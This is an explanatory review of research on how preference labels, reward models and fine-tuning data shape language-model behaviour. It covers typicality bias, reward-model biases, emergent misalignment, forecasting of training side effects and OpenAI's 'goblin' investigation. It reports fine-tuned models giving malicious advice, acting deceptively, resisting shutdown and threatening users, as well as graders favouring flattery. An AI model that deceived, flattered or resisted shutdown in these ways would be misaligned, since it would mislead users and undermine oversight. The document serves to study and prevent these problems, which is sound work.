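A list is easy to see, but labellers may also favour whatever sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to long-standing findings in psychology that people like things they have met before and trust text that is easy to read. They model the score as

score = quality + α × ln P(answer)

Here P(answer) is the probability that a model trained only to predict text would produce the answer, and α is the weight that labellers give to familiarity. Putting this score into the policy formula gives

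new probability ∝ P(answer)^(1 + α/b) × e^(quality/b)

For two equally good jokes, the quality term cancels out. If one was twice as likely as the other before training, it is 2^(1 + α/b) times as likely afterwards, or four times as likely when α and b are both 0.1. Training therefore narrows the range of jokes even when they are all equally good.

To measure α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and found that the more familiar answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α to be 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model they used to measure familiarity.

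The researchers measured familiarity as an average per token (a word or part of a word), but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, α is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. With b at 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.3, and the likelier joke goes from twice to only 2.4 times as likely as the other. Putting 0.57 straight into the formula would give an exponent of 6.7 and make the likelier joke about 100 times as likely.

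The effect could still be large for answers that differ more in familiarity. When two answers differed by one standard deviation, the more familiar one had about 1.42 times the odds of getting the higher rating. With b at 0.1, training raises that factor to the tenth power, which is about 33.

Even when two answers are equally correct, the more familiar one may be clearer, and labellers would be right to reward that. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more familiar one about 54–62% of the time, but that test didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

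Zhang and colleagues also measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. On a scale where 100% means the poems have nothing in common, variety was 45.4% for the original text predictor, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after direct preference optimisation. Typicality bias in the preference labels could explain the last drop, but not the roughly 70% of the total loss that happened during fine-tuning on demonstrations, before any preference labels were used. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can end up with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

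Some of the lost variety is recoverable, because the trained model can still write the less typical poem but rarely offers it first. Asking the model for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer, kept variety at around 30% throughout Tulu's later training. The probabilities may not be essential, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) got similar or better results by asking for many answers without them.

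### Rewriting an answer twice

Because answers with lists may also be longer or better researched, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on counterfactual pairs, which they made in three steps:

1. A language model answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to add more of one feature, such as a list, and is told to change nothing else.
3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.

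The researchers compare the second and third versions and set the original aside, because the rewriter may fix a clumsy sentence or drop a detail while it adds the list. If they compared the version with the list to the original, the reward model might be responding to those other changes. The second and third versions have both been through the rewriter, so the other changes should mostly cancel out.

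The method depends on how well the rewriter isolates the feature. One published example of a vague answer is also formatted as a series of labelled points, so a reward model that favours structure might score it higher for its format rather than its vagueness. In the paper's appendix, the instruction for removing lists repeats the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error, but developers who reuse the instructions will need to correct it.

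Two measures summarise the results. Skew is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice differs from the majority choice of the people who judged the same pair. Developers need both, because a model and a panel could each choose the list in 80 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 40.

Skew doesn't measure the size of the score gap. A reward model that had learned the 0.64 gap perfectly would score the list higher in every pair, so its skew would be 100%. A high skew therefore doesn't show that the reward model has exaggerated what labellers wanted. Developers should also record the average score gap, because the policy formula uses it.

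### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models on 100 pairs for each of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. All four models were trained on the dataset in which the response with a list won 65.5% of the time. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

| Version with more of the feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
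|---|---|---|
| More lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Longer | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| More jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

People liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only 12.6% of those pairs, so the highest skew in the study wasn't an error.

On jargon, the reward models and people disagreed more than half the time. Two judges choosing jargon independently at those rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models' choices didn't help predict which jargon people would accept. One possible reason is that labellers had slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. When a rewriter added jargon without adding knowledge, people mostly rejected it.

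Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 when a reward model chose and −0.12 when people did. On average, the reward model favoured features that people slightly disliked.

For flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the flattering version a little less often than people did. People chose it about 50% of the time, while three commercial models acting as graders (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time. A developer who replaced human labellers with one of these graders would have introduced a preference for flattery that the people didn't have. The graders date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

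The human votes in this comparison are weak evidence. Each pair got only three votes, and for vagueness the voters were the paper's authors, who presumably knew what the study was testing. The paper scores agreement by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three people choosing at random between two options would average 75%, while the actual voters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on flattery. They could also vote for a tie, which lowers the score, but a majority of three is clearly a poor guide to what people want on those two features. Agreement was higher on lists (80.7%) and vagueness (85.7%).

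### Exceptions learned by heart

A reward model can score well on its training data and still apply a crude rule to new answers. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated this by training the same small reward model on 25 different subsets of PRISM, and doing the same with Community Alignment. Each preference pair was in 20 of the subsets and absent from the other five. The researchers compared the probability that the reward models gave to the labeller's choice in the two cases:

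memorisation = average probability when trained on the pair − average probability when not

If the reward models give the right choice in a pair a probability of 0.9 when trained on that pair and 0.4 when not, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5. A score near zero means that the other pairs were enough to predict this one, or that training on it didn't help.

The reward models had learned that answers that are longer or comply with the request tend to win, and they had to memorise the cases where a short answer or a refusal won. Those memorised cases may not help during reinforcement learning, because the policy writes new answers that the reward model has never seen. If a few pharmacists had preferred asking about weight to giving the dose in the training data, a reward model could memorise those pairs and still score the dose higher whenever the wording changed.

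The reward models also relied on cues from how the researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, the strongest predictor of how well a reward model did was which models had written the two answers, because it had learned whose style usually won. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from labellers with no more than secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Those labellers didn't differ from the rest in their English or topics. Verhoeven and colleagues treat this as memorisation of a recruitment artefact, but the second wave may have had different preferences that couldn't be predicted from the rest of the data.

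The most surprising result is that these reward models showed the most memorisation on easy pairs, where the labeller strongly preferred one answer. An efficient learner would apply general rules to those pairs and memorise the difficult ones. In PRISM, the training formula included the strength of the preference, which would encourage this pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the researchers had to infer the strength from other labellers' ratings.

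These are associations, and the scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs. The features the researchers examined explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. The main experiments used a one-billion-parameter model, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Habits that no labeller taught

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text, and the reward model keeps some of the language model's tendencies. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used reward models to score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of these models on the same preference data, but the one based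 on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while the one based on Meta's Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma, which favoured words about relationships. This pattern held across 27 positive versions of the question. It reversed on 27 negative versions, such as ones asking for the worst thing ever, which fits the same preferences. The original Llama and Gemma text predictors had the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training.

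The researchers then trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's training method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

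One-word answers are a narrow test, and the researchers' own reward models had only two or three billion parameters. Still, the comparison holds the labels constant, so it is strong evidence that some habits come from something other than the labels.

This also complicates the explanation for lost variety. If a reward model gives higher scores to text to which its base model assigns high probability, the score contains a term like α × ln P(answer) even when the labellers don't prefer familiar text. The policy would narrow in the same way. HelpSteer's ratings came directly from people, so this effect doesn't explain Zhang and colleagues' estimate, but a developer who sees only the finished policy couldn't tell whether the narrowing came from the labellers or the reward model.

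### Telling the sources apart

Suppose a new reward model favours lists and its developers want to know why. They can train four small reward models, using two unrelated base models and two versions of the data. One version has the original labels. In the other, the developers delete pairs at random until the list wins half of the comparisons in which only one answer has a list. In the earlier invented sample, where the list won 130 times and lost 70 times, they would delete 60 of its wins. They then measure the average score gap on counterfactual pairs. These figures are also invented:

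| Base model | Original labels | Balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.0 |

Balancing the labels lowers the gap by 0.6 with either base model, so that part comes from the preference data. Another 0.3 comes from the choice of base model, since switching from A to B lowers the gap by that much with either set of labels. Balanced labels alone wouldn't be enough for a reward model built on A, because with b at 0.1, the remaining 0.3 would still multiply the odds of a list by e³, or about 20.

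Saving copies of the reward model during training is an easier way to get a clue about where a habit came from. A habit inherited from the base model should be strongest in the early copies and then fade, as in Christian and colleagues' experiment, while a habit learned from the labels should grow. To check for a memorised cue, developers can reuse the test for authors' habits in demonstrations, but leave out one model's answers or the labellers from one wave of recruitment. A large drop in accuracy would suggest a memorised cue, though it could also mean that the omitted labellers want different things.

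None of this reveals a habit that both base models share. If both assume American rules when a question is in English, the four-way comparison won't trace that assumption to either of them. People also have to judge the pairs, with the asker's country or weight specified.

### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues' remedy uses the same rewriting technique. They looked for preference pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label, so that the answer with the feature loses. They then trained existing reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For lists and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs.

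Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for each feature are less even:

| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
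| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. The reward models may have got slightly worse on lists and flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since these models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did. Every rewritten pair puts the feature in the losing answer. The ordinary pairs mixed in for lists could include some where the answer with a list won, but there were three times as many rewritten pairs. Even after the fix, nearly a third of the model's choices conflicted with the majority.

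The number of added pairs also matters. In the invented sample, adding 60 pairs in which the list loses would bring the count to 130 wins and 130 losses. Adding 750 instead would leave the list winning only 14% of the time. For questions about medicines, developers should add pairs in both directions, so that the reply giving a dose wins when the asker is a healthy 75 kg adult and the reply asking about weight wins when nobody has said who is asking.

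Correcting a reward model's preference for one feature can also strengthen its preference for another. *Reward Bias Substitution* explains that many different scoring rules can fit the same comparisons. If answers with lists are usually longer too, a reward model that can no longer reward lists may reward length more, and the policy will grow wordier. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried correcting for length, jargon and vagueness together. Skew fell for all three, but the RewardBench score also fell by about 0.9%. They didn't train a policy with any of the corrected reward models, so we don't know whether a chatbot would have behaved better.

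### Testing a new reward model

The sample sizes below are suggestions. With 100 pairs, a measured skew of 50% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction, and with 400 pairs by about five. Five votes on each of 400 pairs would cost $1,000 per feature at $0.50 a vote, and more if the voters are pharmacists.

1. Choose the features to test. Include those that predicted the labels in the preference data, and any that could hurt someone, such as giving a dose without asking about weight.
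2. For each feature, take 400 real prompts and make counterfactual pairs by rewriting twice. Read 50 of the pairs, and change the instructions if the rewriter has altered anything else.
3. Have five people judge each pair without telling them which feature is under test. Use people with relevant knowledge where facts matter, and report how often they agree.
4. Calculate the skew, the miscalibration and the average score gap. Do this separately for different kinds of prompt, because a list may help with a recipe and spoil a letter of condolence.
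5. Measure how often the starting policy shows the feature, and put that rate and the score gap into the formula with the planned penalty strength. Investigate any feature whose predicted rate people would object to, even if the gap looks small.
6. Have the starting policy write 16 answers to each prompt, and compare how often the feature appears in all the answers with how often it appears in the highest-scoring ones. This uses the real spread of scores, which the formula ignores.
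7. If a feature looks excessive, run the four-way comparison of base models and labels before choosing a remedy. Test the reward model on answers from a source left out of its training.
8. Correct only the features on which people reliably disagree with the reward model. Add pairs in which the feature should win as well as pairs in which it should lose.
9. Repeat the tests for every feature after each correction, using new prompts.

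## Predicting side effects before the full training run

Developers can test whether a reward model favours lists or flattery because somebody already suspects that it does. Training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that don't appear in the data, where nobody has thought to test it.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for, and the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, didn't do this.

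Betley's group also fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds. According to Ye and colleagues, this gave the model a nineteenth-century persona that extended well beyond the subject of birds.

A reader of the first dataset would notice the security holes, but the teaching material has similar holes and had no such effect. In the second dataset, a reader would find some old bird names. Reading all of either dataset would not show how a model would generalise from it.

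The format of the data matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of several datasets but kept their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than the versions written as advice or chat.

Deleting the bad answers may not help either. In an experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), student models wrote answers and a teacher model guided their training on them. A filter removed the misaligned and incoherent answers, 15–20% of the total, before the students could learn from them, but this made almost no difference. For example, 39.6% of the Llama student's test answers were misaligned with the filter, compared with 39.3% without it.

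Researchers don't agree on why these side effects happen. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three explanations: fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona already in the model, the model picks up the intent implied by the data, or the cause lies in the training process itself. Without an accepted theory, developers have to judge a prediction method by its results.

### Reading the data

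The simplest method is to read the data and guess its effects. Ye and colleagues, from the research organisation Transluce and Berkeley, tested this with 21 machine-learning researchers and 64 datasets of about 150 examples each. For each dataset, participants chose which of eight behaviours it would induce, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. In 63% of trials, they picked a behaviour that the dataset did induce. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in 86%.

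Random guessing would have scored 50%, because most of the datasets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. If we count only the behaviour each dataset was chosen to represent, the people scored 21%, the model scored 57%, and guessing would have scored 12.5%.

The stricter score is probably the better measure of what a reader can learn from the data. About 67% of the datasets induced resistance to shutdown, so someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the human researchers on the looser score. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the main behaviour, it usually answered shutdown resistance, and most of its remaining correct answers were that one.

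People might do better with more time. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in 65% of trials they didn't look beyond the ten examples they saw first.

A developer's real task is harder than this test, which supplied the possible side effects in a list of eight behaviours. A person who sees "nineteenth-century persona" on the list can connect it with old bird names, but a developer without the list would have to think of it themselves. Every dataset also had at least one of the listed side effects, so "none of these" was never the right answer and nobody could raise a false alarm.

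Ye and colleagues also tried an open-ended version on a much larger collection of datasets. A model proposed four possible side effects for each dataset, and at least one matched the main side effect in 81% of cases. But a second model that already knew the main side effect did the matching. A developer would have four guesses for every dataset, including the harmless ones, and no known answer to check them against.

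### A structured forecast

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a particular failure more common, which is closer to the question developers face. They test for 16 failures, including deception and sycophancy, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They count a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the changes harmless training usually causes in the same model.

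GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance here. It was right 48.8% of the time on a test set in which half the cases had emerged. The datasets and trained models differed from those in the other study, so 86% and 48.8% aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests how much the list had helped.

Chen and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into steps:

1. An auditing model, GPT-5, samples 100–200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples, searches for patterns, and writes a short report on the harmful ones and how common they are.
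2. A second model reads the report and some of the examples. For each failure, it scores how coherently the data push a model towards it, and the researchers average five such readings.
3. A logistic regression turns the scores into a probability. It also uses the dataset's highest score for any failure, how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already shows it.

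The formula gives the most weight to the highest score. For a case that is average in every respect, it predicts a 12% chance that the failure will emerge. If the score for that failure and the highest score are both one standard deviation above average, the chance rises to 48%. A dataset that pushes strongly towards any one failure therefore raises the forecast for all of them, which fits what happened with insecure code.

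The researchers fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones, using datasets they hadn't used to fit it. The table compares forecasters by AUC, which measures how well they rank cases (guessing scores 0.5).

| Forecaster | AUC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned for forecasting | 0.682 |
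| How often the failure emerged in the past | 0.713 |
| The same, plus the target model's starting rate | 0.736 |
| The structured forecast | 0.801 |

Much of the score comes from knowing which failures are common. That knowledge can't help a developer choose between two datasets, because it gives both the same forecast. When Chen and colleagues compared cases within a single failure, forecasts based only on past frequency scored 0.500, while forecasters that read the data scored about 0.80.

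The structured forecast was right only 69.7% of the time on the balanced test set. Its Brier score was 0.134 (lower is better), compared with about 0.173 for always forecasting 22%, the actual share of cases that emerged. The structured forecast also gives little help in predicting which of two models a dataset will affect more, since only the starting rate differs between them.

It is unclear how useful the forecasts are for cleaning data. The researchers used them to remove 244 of 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public set of conversations. Misalignment on the multiple-choice questions fell, but for GPT-4.1, removing 244 examples at random lowered it more. In long test conversations, training on the filtered data had no clear benefit over training on the full data. Each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and the researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning.

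### Running the data through an untrained model

Developers who have access to a model's weights can look at how it represents the data before training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, call this prediction task Data2Behavior. Their method runs every training example through the model and averages the activations at the final token. It then adds that average, h, to the model's ordinary activations, a, while the model answers test questions:

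new activations = a + k × h

The scaling factor k sets the strength of the effect. If the model starts naming pandas as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training on the data would have the same result.

The researchers tried this on data from teachers with a hidden preference, the kind used to study subliminal learning. The figures are the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named the teacher's favourite.

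| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low (22% predicted, 98.4% observed). The last is wrong about the direction as well.

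Wang and colleagues tried scaling factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which a developer couldn't identify without knowing the outcome. Their appendix describes the choice as the largest factor at which the model stays coherent, a rule that a developer could apply before training. However, no factor would have made the Reagan prediction accurate. In a separate test, the rate was 15–19% at a factor of 1, 18–21% at 2, and 12% or less at 3, as the model began to produce nonsense.

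Fine-tuning in general may partly explain the fall in the New York rate. Ordinary training data, from a teacher with no special liking for the city, reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the New York data may have pushed it up slightly. The method didn't predict the fall with either dataset. The researchers also set a prediction to zero if it changed the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied by model and task, so the zeros they report for ordinary data don't show that the method works without such adjustments.

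A safety test gives another reason to doubt that the average activations capture the data's effect. Fine-tuning on harmless examples about safety topics raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 41.85%. Adding twice the average activations raised it to 47.25%, but subtracting twice the average also raised it, to 48.0%. If the average captured the data's effect, we would expect subtracting it to lower the rate.

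The datasets with hidden preferences were also unmixed, meaning every example came from a teacher with the preference. In a real dataset, perhaps one example in 20 would come from such a teacher, and the preference's contribution to the average would shrink in proportion. Even so, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, gave a Llama model traits such as overconfidence by altering the data for only 5% of prompts in each of two training stages.

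Persona vectors avoid the averaging problem by scoring each example separately. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025. For "evil", for instance, researchers find the direction as they would a steering vector, from an evil system prompt and a kind one. They then measure how much further a training answer lies along that direction than the answer the model would have given itself:

score = direction · (activations for the training answer − activations for the model's own answer)

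The dot stands for projection, which measures how far the difference points in the chosen direction. Suppose a training answer scores 5 on a scale for flattery. Training on it should change little if the model's own answer scores 4.5, but is more likely to teach flattery if the model's own answer scores 1.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of screening by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining. The unwanted trait fell substantially in every setting they tried. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 seconds without the comparison with the model's own answers. However, half the examples in each dataset were harmful, so the tests don't show how well the method would find a few bad examples among thousands.

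The developer also has to name the trait first, and even a direction for general misalignment may not work across datasets. Li and colleagues extracted such directions from two OLMo models, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code, and found that the two directions were almost unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

For preference pairs, developers can look for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, much as Movva and colleagues did. Bhalla and colleagues applied this approach to Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, and found that training on it made a model easier to trick into harmful answers.

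### A pilot run

A pilot run is a small experiment that developers can use instead of prediction. They train either a small model on the data or the intended model on part of it, then test what changes.

Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether results carry over to other models. They fine-tuned five other models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 6,575 datasets that had caused side effects in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became significantly more common in all five. For the largest model alone, the figure was 82%. Side effects that were hard to foresee carried over less often, appearing in all five models 53% of the time if all the auditing models had missed them, compared with 84% if they had predicted them.

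Developers can't use these figures to judge how far to trust a pilot that finds no side effects. Every dataset had already caused a problem in the small model, so the study can't show how often a larger model develops a problem that the pilot missed. The researchers also counted any significant increase, even one much smaller than the original. Some datasets didn't produce their side effect when the researchers trained on them again, so a single pilot isn't enough.

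Chen and colleagues tested whether the behavior of weaker models after training helps predict that of stronger ones. When they gave frontier models a table showing how weaker models had behaved after training on the same data, the frontier models' AUC at predicting side effects rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. The first weaker model provided most of the gain, and using more than about seven brought no further improvement.

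A pilot that uses only part of the data can miss rare harmful examples. If 200 harmful examples from one supplier are mixed into a dataset of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain two on average and none 13.5% of the time, so the pilot will probably find nothing. Running a separate pilot on each supplier's data is better. If one shows a problem, a second pilot can include that supplier's examples at their real proportion to test whether the problem still appears.

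Every pilot needs a control model trained on the same amount of ordinary data in the same format, as in the subliminal-learning experiments. Without one, a developer would have blamed the New York data for a fall that ordinary data also caused. Testing for many failures also produces false alarms. With 16 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate on each, 56% of harmless datasets would fail at least one.

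The result of a test can depend on which questions it uses. Li and colleagues measured how far each test question lay from the training prompts in the untrained model's activations. After training on harmful data, closer questions tended to draw more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They calculated the correlation from groups of up to 20 questions and chose the best layer of each model, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

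Developers should therefore test the pilot model on questions both close to and far from the training data. If the demonstrations give paracetamol doses without asking about the patient, a close question could be about ibuprofen and a distant one about whether a landlord can keep a deposit. The model might answer the landlord question by assuming a country instead of asking which one. Some tests should be long conversations, since multiple-choice results may not carry over to them.

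A model can learn its task well in a pilot run and still be unsafe. *TuneAhead* (2026) forecasts fine-tuning performance from dataset statistics and a short trial run, but warns developers not to treat the forecast as a safety filter.

### How many alarms are real

Harmful datasets are presumably rare, so even a fairly accurate test is hard to use. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer screens 10,000 datasets and one in 100 is harmful. The test catches 86% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and clears 86% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

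| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,386 | 8,514 | 9,900 |

Of the 1,472 alarms, 86 (about 6%) are real. A developer who discarded every dataset that raised an alarm would throw away about 16 harmless datasets for each harmful one. The test in Ye and colleagues' study included no harmless datasets, so the model's 86% measures neither sensitivity nor specificity, and the share of alarms that are real could be higher or lower than 6%.

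The screening still helps because it reduces the number of datasets that need a closer look from 10,000 to 1,472, and only 14 of the 8,528 it clears are harmful. If a second test is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about 28% of the datasets that both tests flag will be harmful. Two language models reading the same examples are unlikely to make independent mistakes, so a pilot run is a better second test than having another model read the examples.

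### Which method to use at which cost

The GPU times below come from the experiments above, which used small datasets and a single GPU. They don't include the time needed to write test questions and judge answers.

| Method | Approximate cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A model reads a sample and lists possible side effects | A few model calls | On every dataset |
| Structured forecast | One audit per dataset and five short readings per failure, plus about 1,000 past results to fit the formula | On every dataset, if suitable past results exist |
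| Persona vectors | 1–2.5 minutes per 1,000 examples, and access to the weights | When there is a named trait to look for |
| Data2Behavior | 7–12 minutes per dataset, and access to the weights | For research, but not to approve a dataset |
| Pilot run | 0.5–2 hours per fine-tuned model | After an alarm, and before any large or sensitive training run |

For small datasets, there is little reason to rely on a prediction, because a pilot with three runs on the new data and three on ordinary data would take only 3–12 hours of processor time. Developers with thousands of datasets can have a model read them all, run pilots on those it flags, and add a random sample of the rest to estimate how many problems the model misses. Given what happened with Claude Opus 4.7's business training, a dataset that teaches a model to deal with customers or patients should get a pilot even if nobody finds anything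 wrong with it.

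## Tracing a learned habit back to the signal that taught it

Even careful pilot runs will miss some side effects. When one reaches users, developers have to work backwards from the behaviour to find which of many training signals produced it. In April 2026 OpenAI published an unusually full account of its search for the source of one such habit, talking about goblins.

### Following the goblins

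In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. ChatGPT was using the words in metaphors, and the increase didn't look alarming at that stage.

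GPT-5.4 brought many more of them, and this time the investigators split ChatGPT's traffic by condition. Users could choose a personality for the chatbot. One of these, Nerdy, had a system prompt telling the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, so the ratio of mentions per response was

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

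Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses. The investigators therefore knew where to look, but the difference had several possible explanations. The Nerdy prompt calls for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

The investigators then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the scores of answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. They compared answers within the same task because goblin answers could otherwise score higher just because goblins came up in easier tasks.

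The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage in each. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. If there were 21, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and a reward with no bias either way would reach 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time. Even a small advantage could matter, because reinforcement learning can turn a slight difference in scores into a strong habit.

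It is also unclear whether the reward responded to the word "goblin" itself. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in general, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. Developers could test this with counterfactual pairs, for example by changing "a little goblin in your code" to "a little glitch in your code".

None of this explained why goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations. The investigators therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. A habit can thus spread to every condition and still be concentrated in one. To use invented figures, if the rate rose from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it, both would have risen tenfold, but the rate with the prompt would still be 100 times the rate without it.

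Finally, they searched the demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning of the next model, GPT-5.5, and found many that contained "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be tics as well, though most of the frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
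4. Developers reuse some of those answers as demonstrations.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the word.

By the fourth step the model has become a teacher, and it passes on a habit that no person chose to demonstrate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI responded by adding an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of these creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The instruction suppresses the habit in one product but doesn't remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that lets users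 restore the goblin references.

The account is persuasive, but it leaves out figures needed to check it. It gives no absolute rates, so the 175% rise could have started from one answer in 100,000 or one in 100. It also doesn't give the average score advantage of the creature answers. Most importantly, OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether goblins still appeared in its answers. Measuring how much the creature demonstrations contributed to GPT-5.5's habit would take a second retraining without them. OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

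The designers of the reward presumably took for granted that rewarding playfulness would produce varied kinds of playfulness and would affect only the personality the reward was meant for.

### Sycophancy, from label to release

A text search can count uses of the word "goblin". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the facts don't warrant it, is harder to count because someone has to judge whether the agreement was deserved. It is also a more serious fault, and researchers have looked for it at every stage from the labels to the released model.

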